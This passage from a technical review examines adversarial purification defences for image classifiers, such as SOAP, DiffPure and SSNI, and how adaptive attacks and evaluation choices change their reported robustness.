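These methods still need an overall budget. *Divide and Conquer* replaces t* with t_l, t_s and τ. Its noise levels on ImageNet are two and four times those on CIFAR-10. MANI-Pure keeps t* at 100 steps and adds γ and the number of bands. FreqPure adds two frequency cut-offs and the phase limit δ.

Both papers tuned their new settings by comparing clean and robust accuracy, and neither describes using separate validation images. *MANI-Pure* chose eight bands and γ = 1.8 on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy was highest at γ = 1.6, so the choice of 1.8 depended on a simulated attack.

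TARO, the purifier of Wesego and Rooshenas, shows how such a setting can depend on the attack. It denoises the image at a high and a low noise level and moves it towards

coarse result + g · (fine result − coarse result)

where g controls how much fine detail to restore. In the basic version, raising g from 1.5 to 2 lowered robust accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack from 87.04 to 79.68 per cent, but raised it under an ℓ2 attack from 69.33 to 72.91. Wesego and Rooshenas acknowledge that g needs careful selection for each kind of attack.

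Extra settings also increase the compute needed for tuning and make overfitting easier. Testing five values of t* requires five simulated attacks, while testing five values for each of t_l, t_s and τ requires up to 125. With only 512 test images, the best of 125 results is likely to depend more on chance than the best of five.

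## Attackers who know how the budget is chosen

Every rule that sets the budget without a label relies on a measurement of the received image. SOAP uses the auxiliary loss, SSNI uses the score norm, and the threshold version of PixelDefend uses the image's probability. But the attacker can alter the received image within ε_adv. These rules therefore depend on the unstated assumption that an attacker who changes the predicted class cannot also control the measurement.

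The premise can fail if the attacker finds an image that the classifier gets wrong but whose measurement is typical of clean images. The rule then chooses a small budget, and most of the attack reaches the classifier, although a larger budget might have removed it.

The attacker may also exploit the purifier itself. The result of purification depends on the starting image, so an attacker can look for one that the purifier turns into a wrong class at every budget. Knowing the exact size of the attack would then not help the defender choose a budget.

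An attacker who knows how the budget is chosen can make the rule choose a smaller budget or can steer the purifier. As with ordinary attacks, a researcher can tell these failures apart by comparing the rule's accuracy with oracle accuracy. A fixed budget prevents the first failure but not the second.

### SOAP's test of an informed attacker

The main tests of SOAP used attacks on the network's classification loss that ignored the purifier. Shi and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows which auxiliary loss the purifier uses and maximises

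L_cls(x_adv, y) − β · L_aux(x_adv)

At β = 0 this is the ordinary attack. With a positive β, the attacker searches for a misclassified image with a low auxiliary loss, so that it looks clean to the purifier. With a negative β, the attacker raises both the classification loss and the auxiliary loss.

Neither version helped the attacker. With a positive β, accuracy after purification rose for the reconstruction and agreement losses and stayed about the same for rotation. With a negative β, the attacks did less damage even before purification, and accuracy after purification rose for all three losses. Shi and colleagues concluded that an attacker gains no straightforward advantage from knowing the defence.

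Their own explanation suggests that the attack was weak. They write that the auxiliary term interferes with the gradient of the classification loss, but an attacker can always drop that term by setting β = 0. A competent attacker who knows more will therefore do at least as well as the ordinary attack. If accuracy rises as β moves away from zero, the attacker's search has become less effective, so the rise is little evidence that the defence is strong.

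The objective also measures both losses before purification and ignores the label after purification, which is the one that matters. For ResNet-18 with the agreement loss, ordinary PGD had already reduced accuracy before purification to 0.15 per cent, so the attacker could gain almost nothing by reducing it further. A low auxiliary loss doesn't guarantee a small budget either, because SOAP's rule can give even clean images a positive budget.

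### From 51 to 3.7 per cent

Croce and colleagues tested the same ResNet-18 with Shi and colleagues' code and trained network. On the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, its clean accuracy after purification was 83.7 per cent. They first ran a single-step FGSM attack that ignored the purifier, and robust accuracy was 54.5 per cent. This was close to the reported 51.02 per cent, so the defence was working as published.

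A 1,000-step attack that took the purifier into account then reduced SOAP's robust accuracy to 3.7 per cent, compared with zero without any defence. Unlike the attack in the earlier test, this one tried to make the classifier mislabel the images that the purifier produces, including the intermediate ones.

Croce and colleagues point out a warning sign in the original results. PGD takes 20 steps and FGSM takes one, so PGD should normally be the stronger attack, but SOAP was often less accurate under FGSM. On CIFAR-100, with Wide-ResNet-28 and the agreement loss, its accuracy was 31.40 per cent under FGSM and 37.53 per cent under PGD. The PGD evaluation therefore probably missed some errors.

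Croce and colleagues designed their attack on SOAP to push all the intermediate images towards a wrong class, which suggests that a different budget would seldom have helped. If so, a better selection rule could not restore SOAP's accuracy. They do not report which budgets SOAP chose under the attack, or what accuracy an oracle would have reached. Shi and colleagues measured an oracle accuracy of 62.29 per cent under PGD, but that figure applies only to attackers who ignore the purifier.

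### Purifiers that knew the attack size

The same study shows that even a well-chosen budget may help little. The purifier Hedge Defense, with a budget of 8/255, equal to the attacker's, raised the accuracy of three robust classifiers by 3 to 9 points under attacks that weren't designed to counter it. It changes the image to increase the classification loss summed over all classes. The idea is that a wrong prediction produces stronger gradients than a correct one, so the purifier should overturn it more easily.

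The gain disappeared when Croce and colleagues attacked the classifier and the purifier together, even though the defender knew the attack size exactly. With Hedge Defense, the best of the three classifiers scored 61.0 per cent, down from 63.0 without it. The second stayed at 59.2 per cent, and the third rose from 45.0 to 45.2.

The table compares Hedge Defense with three other purifiers, all under 8/255 attacks on CIFAR-10.

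| Purifier | Purification budget | Reported robust accuracy | Re-evaluated | Classifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge Defense | Equal to the attack | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Mao and colleagues | Twice the attack | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| AID-purifier | A fixed limit | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| SOAP | Chosen for each image | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |

Doubling the budget did not help either, although the result for Mao and colleagues' purifier is less certain. The purifier compares each image with others processed at the same time, and the re-evaluation used groups of 50 images instead of 512, which may have weakened the defence.

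AID-purifier uses a second network to estimate how likely it is that an image has been attacked, then changes the image to lower that estimate. Its developers had tested an attacker who targets both the classifier and this second network, and found the combined attack no more effective than the ordinary one. SOAP's test gave much the same result, and this one was equally misleading. AID-purifier raised accuracy from 49.3 to 56.0 per cent under attacks that ignored it, but under a direct attack, accuracy was 5.5 points lower than with no purifier.

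Purification can make a robust classifier perform worse because it lets the image move further from the original. If the attack and the purifier can each change a colour value by 8/255, the classifier may receive a value 16/255 away from the original. Training on adversarial examples prepares a classifier mainly for changes of about the size used in training. An attacker who can steer the purifier may in effect add part of the defender's budget to their own.

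Purification can still help a classifier that has little robustness. On images of house numbers, AID-purifier raised accuracy under attacks of size 12/255 from 10.5 to 29.1 per cent, although a longer attack reduced this to 25.0 per cent. But Croce and colleagues could reach more than 40 per cent on the same images with ordinary adversarial training. Five of the nine test-time defences in their study used classifiers that were already robust, and none of the five improved on the classifier alone.

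PixelDefend had failed in a similar way several years earlier. Song and colleagues considered a direct attack on their purifier impractical because it would take too much computation and because gradients fade as they pass back through the pixel-by-pixel process. A 2018 attack avoided both problems by using BPDA to approximate the purifier's gradient. Robust accuracy at 8/255 fell to 9 per cent (as listed by Lee and Kim), compared with the 46 per cent that Song and colleagues had reported under a PGD attack that ignored the purifier.

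### How the choice of attack changes DiffPure's score

Croce and colleagues recommend evaluating test-time defences by attacking the whole defence, trying attacks that need no gradients, and either averaging over the defence's randomness or fixing it. An attack designed for a particular defence should also do more damage than one that ignores the defence. If the designed attack does less, as in SOAP's own test, the researcher should suspect a problem with the attack.

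By default, AutoAttack returns the original image whenever it fails to fool the classifier. If a researcher runs it on a robust classifier and passes the results to a purifier, many of the supposedly attacked images are clean, which can inflate the measured accuracy. In a test of Hedge Defense, this default raised measured accuracy from 65.9 to 69.2 per cent.

Lee and Kim adapted this advice to diffusion purifiers. They recommend using PGD+EOT rather than BPDA or AutoAttack, and computing gradients through the whole purifier or, if that takes too much memory, through their shortened denoising process.

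When only the attack changed and both attacks used the better gradients, DiffPure's accuracy under the 8/255 limit fell from 63.60 per cent with AutoAttack to 46.84 per cent with PGD+EOT. Under an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, the difference was only about two points.

*Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* tests three diffusion purifiers on CIFAR-10 under five attacks, each with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Diff-PGD and DiffAttack use diffusion models to construct the attack. The table gives the accuracies at fixed noise levels, without sample-specific noise injection (SSNI).

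| Attack | DiffPure | GDMP | Lee and Kim |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA+EOT | 81.90% | 79.88% | 88.40% |
| AutoAttack | 66.73% | 64.48% | 69.92% |
| Diff-PGD | 54.95% | 41.45% | 59.02% |
| PGD+EOT | 47.98% | 36.72% | 56.05% |
| DiffAttack | 47.16% | 54.27% | 56.04% |

DiffPure mislabels 18 per cent of images under BPDA+EOT and 52 per cent under PGD+EOT, with the same purifier, classifier and noise level. The ranking of defences can also depend on the attack, as GDMP is 7 points better than DiffPure under DiffAttack but 11 points worse under PGD+EOT.

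A weak attack can only make a defence look stronger than it is, so the lowest figure in each column is the most informative. A stricter measure would count an image as safe only if the classifier labels it correctly under all five attacks.

These differences are far larger than the effect of choosing the noise level for each image. SSNI raises DiffPure's robust accuracy by 0.2 to 1.2 points under the five attacks, while the choice of attack changes it by nearly 35 points. An evaluation error could therefore easily hide any benefit from a better budget, or look like one.

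### When the attacker knows the random noise

PGD+EOT accounts for a diffusion purifier's randomness, but the attacker still does not know which random values the purifier will use. Let L(δ, w) be the classification loss when the attacker makes the change δ and the purifier draws the random values w. Then

max over δ of [average over w of L(δ, w)] ≤ average over w of [max over δ of L(δ, w)]

On the left, the attacker must choose one change that works well on average over the random values. On the right, the attacker sees those values first and chooses the best change for them, so the right side is larger whenever no single change is best for all of them.

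Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, measured how much this knowledge helps an attacker. They built two versions of DiffPure. The one based on the DDPM sampler is random both when it adds noise to the image and when it removes it, while the one based on the DDIM sampler is random only when it adds noise. The table gives their accuracies on CIFAR-10, with the figures for known random values as listed by Hoang and colleagues.

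| Condition | DDPM version | DDIM version |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.94% | 88.38% |
| Attacker averages over 10 random runs | 47.27% | 42.19% |
| Attacker knows all the random values | 16.8% | 4.98% |

When the attacker knew only the values used to add noise, the DDPM version kept much of its robustness because its denoising was still unpredictable, but the DDIM version lost nearly all of its robustness. The two should have had similar results if diffusion purification worked as usually explained, with the added noise overwhelming the attack. Liu and colleagues conclude that these purifiers resist attacks mainly by hiding the most effective direction of attack, and that they can be weak at removing an attack.

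A higher noise level t* masks more of the attack, but it also makes the purifier less predictable. Lee and Kim found that robust accuracy under PGD+EOT peaked near 200 steps, but some of the improvement over 100 steps may have come from unpredictability rather than better cleaning. A researcher could separate the two effects by varying t* again against an attacker who knows the random values.

DiffPure may still be useful despite the results for known random values, because a defender can draw new values for every input and keep them secret. Liu and colleagues consider their attack realistic if the attacker knows the seed or starting state of the random number generator, and Hoang and colleagues concede that the setting may be less practical. If the defender protects the generator, true robust accuracy probably lies between the last two rows of the table. Secrecy helps less if the attacker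 can submit the same image repeatedly.

Better training can help the purifier remove an attack. Liu and colleagues trained the diffusion model on adversarial changes as well as ordinary noise. When the attacker knew the random values, accuracy rose from 4.98 to 39.16 per cent for the DDIM version, with almost no change in clean accuracy. For the DDPM version, it rose only from 16.8 to 17.09 per cent.

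PurSAMERE's best radius depends on whether the attacker knows the purifier. The adaptive attacker knows its fixed noise samples, so the defence does not rely on secret randomness. Hoang and colleagues compare its 69.08 per cent at radius 3 with the 39.16 per cent of Liu and colleagues, but the comparison may not be fair. Hoang and colleagues list both results under a BPDA attack, while Liu and colleagues describe their attack as PGD. If Liu and colleagues differentiated through the purifier, their defence faced the stronger attack.

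Purifiers differ in how much they depend on randomness. When Croce and colleagues fixed the random values in the defence by Mao and colleagues, its accuracy fell only from 58.4 to 56.4 per cent.

### Which selection rules have faced a direct attack

An attack on the whole defence does not necessarily test the rule that chooses the budget. For example, the appendices of *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (SSNI) describe PGD+EOT and BPDA+EOT attacks that recalculate the noise level at every step, so the attacker always faces the amount of noise that SSNI would use.

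Neither attack is described as passing gradients through the calculation of the noise level. The PGD+EOT attack computes the level once per step, before the 20 purification runs whose gradients it averages. The gradient formula does include the level as a function of the image, which leaves some doubt about whether gradients pass through it. But the level is a whole number of noising steps, so passing a gradient through it would require an approximation, and the appendices describe none. The BPDA+EOT attack treats the purifier as if it returned its input unchanged, so its gradient contains no information about how the level changes with the image.

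Both attacks also maximise only the classification loss. The attacker learns the new noise level after each step but gets no guidance on how to lower it. The results are therefore evidence that SSNI works against attackers who know the purifier, but they don't show whether it works against attackers who try to manipulate the score norm.

Such an attacker could benefit from lowering the score norm. In the earlier sigmoid example without a bias, lowering it from 40 above the clean mean to the mean would cut the noise from 88 steps to 50. This would probably help the attack, since DiffPure's robust accuracy under PGD+EOT peaks near 200 steps. Raising the norm would have much less effect, because the sigmoid caps the noise at 100 steps.

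An attacker may find it hard to keep the norm low while changing the predicted class. In the experiment with attacks of different sizes, the norm rose with the size of the attack. But those attacks were not designed to keep it low, so they do not show how low an attacker who tried to could push it.

Croce and colleagues tested an attack that accounted for the adaptive step size in Yoon and colleagues' purifier. They first left the step-size calculation out of the gradient for simplicity, and robust accuracy was 33.7 per cent, compared with the reported 69.71. Including the calculation did not make the attack stronger, which is consistent with the step size depending almost entirely on the noise that the purifier itself adds. The result may not carry over to SSNI, which measures the score norm before adding its noise.

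The next table summarises the tests described so far.

| Selection rule | What it measures | What the attacks took into account |
|---|---|---|
| SOAP | Auxiliary loss | The auxiliary loss before purification; separately, the purifier's output |
| Yoon and colleagues' step size | Change in the score | The whole purifier, with and without the step-size calculation |
| SSNI | Score norm | The whole purifier, with the noise level recalculated at every step |
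| PixelDefend's threshold | Probability of the image | The classifier only |
| Xing and colleagues' threshold | Movement of CLIP's vector under weak noise | CLIP only |

The two thresholds need the strongest evidence of robustness, because an attacker who gets an image past either one avoids purification altogether. SSNI fails more gradually, since even a typical clean image receives half the base noise level.

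A convincing test of a selection rule would let the attacker influence the selection signal and would measure the attacker's success after purification. It would also report the chosen budgets and the same purifier's accuracy at a fixed budget. If the fixed budget did better under this attack, the rule would have added a weakness for the attacker to exploit.

### What an adaptive attack costs

Defenders can reply that such attacks take a lot of computation and need full access to the model. Croce and colleagues also suggest that a defence's slowness could be an advantage if it forces the attacker to use more computing time than the defender.

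SOAP, for example, takes 518 times as long as ordinary classification. A 1,000-step attack has to run the purifier at each step, so it takes as long as roughly 518,000 ordinary classifications. On hardware that normally classifies 1,000 images a second, that is about nine minutes per image. This would hardly stop someone who needs to alter one image, though it might discourage someone who needs to alter millions.

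The defender spends compute on every input, attacked or not. If one attack takes as much compute as purifying 1,000 images, the attackers use more compute in total than the defender only when they have altered more than one input in 1,000.

Diffusion purifiers take more computation to attack. Lee and Kim's standard test on CIFAR-10 uses 200 attack steps and averages 20 purification runs at each, or 4,000 runs per image. DiffPure takes 3.93 seconds per image in the SSNI tests, so 4,000 runs in sequence would take more than four hours. Using a fifth as many denoising steps would reduce this to under an hour, not counting the time to compute gradients. An attacker can also process many runs in parallel.

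Shortcuts of this kind are often good enough for an attacker. For example, Croce and colleagues attacked a five-step version of Hedge Defense and used the resulting images against the full 20-step version.

The argument about access has more support. Lee and Kim's purifier had a clean accuracy of 90.16 per cent. Square Attack, which uses only the model's outputs, reduced this by less than one percentage point, to 89.38 per cent, while PGD+EOT with full access reduced it to 55.82 per cent.

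Shi and colleagues also tested SOAP on handwritten digits against attackers who could only ask the model for labels. These attackers trained a substitute network, starting from 150 test images, and ran FGSM on it. SOAP's accuracy stayed between 90 and 98 per cent, but FGSM is a weak attack and digits are an easy task. Much of this robustness was present before purification, when accuracy was between 79 and 97 per cent.

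Some defences fail even against attackers with very little access. One purifier in the study by Croce and colleagues changes the image to make the classifier more confident in its current prediction. Its developers reported 79.2 per cent robust accuracy. An attack that used only the predicted labels and up to 10,000 queries reduced this to 66.6 per cent, the same as the classifier's accuracy without the purifier.

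Full access may also be easier to get than it seems. Many diffusion purifiers combine a published diffusion model with a published classifier, and an attacker can download both. The attacker may not know the exact settings, but Lee and Kim found that assuming the wrong sampler (DDIM instead of DDPM, or the reverse) raised robust accuracy by only about 2 to 3 points.
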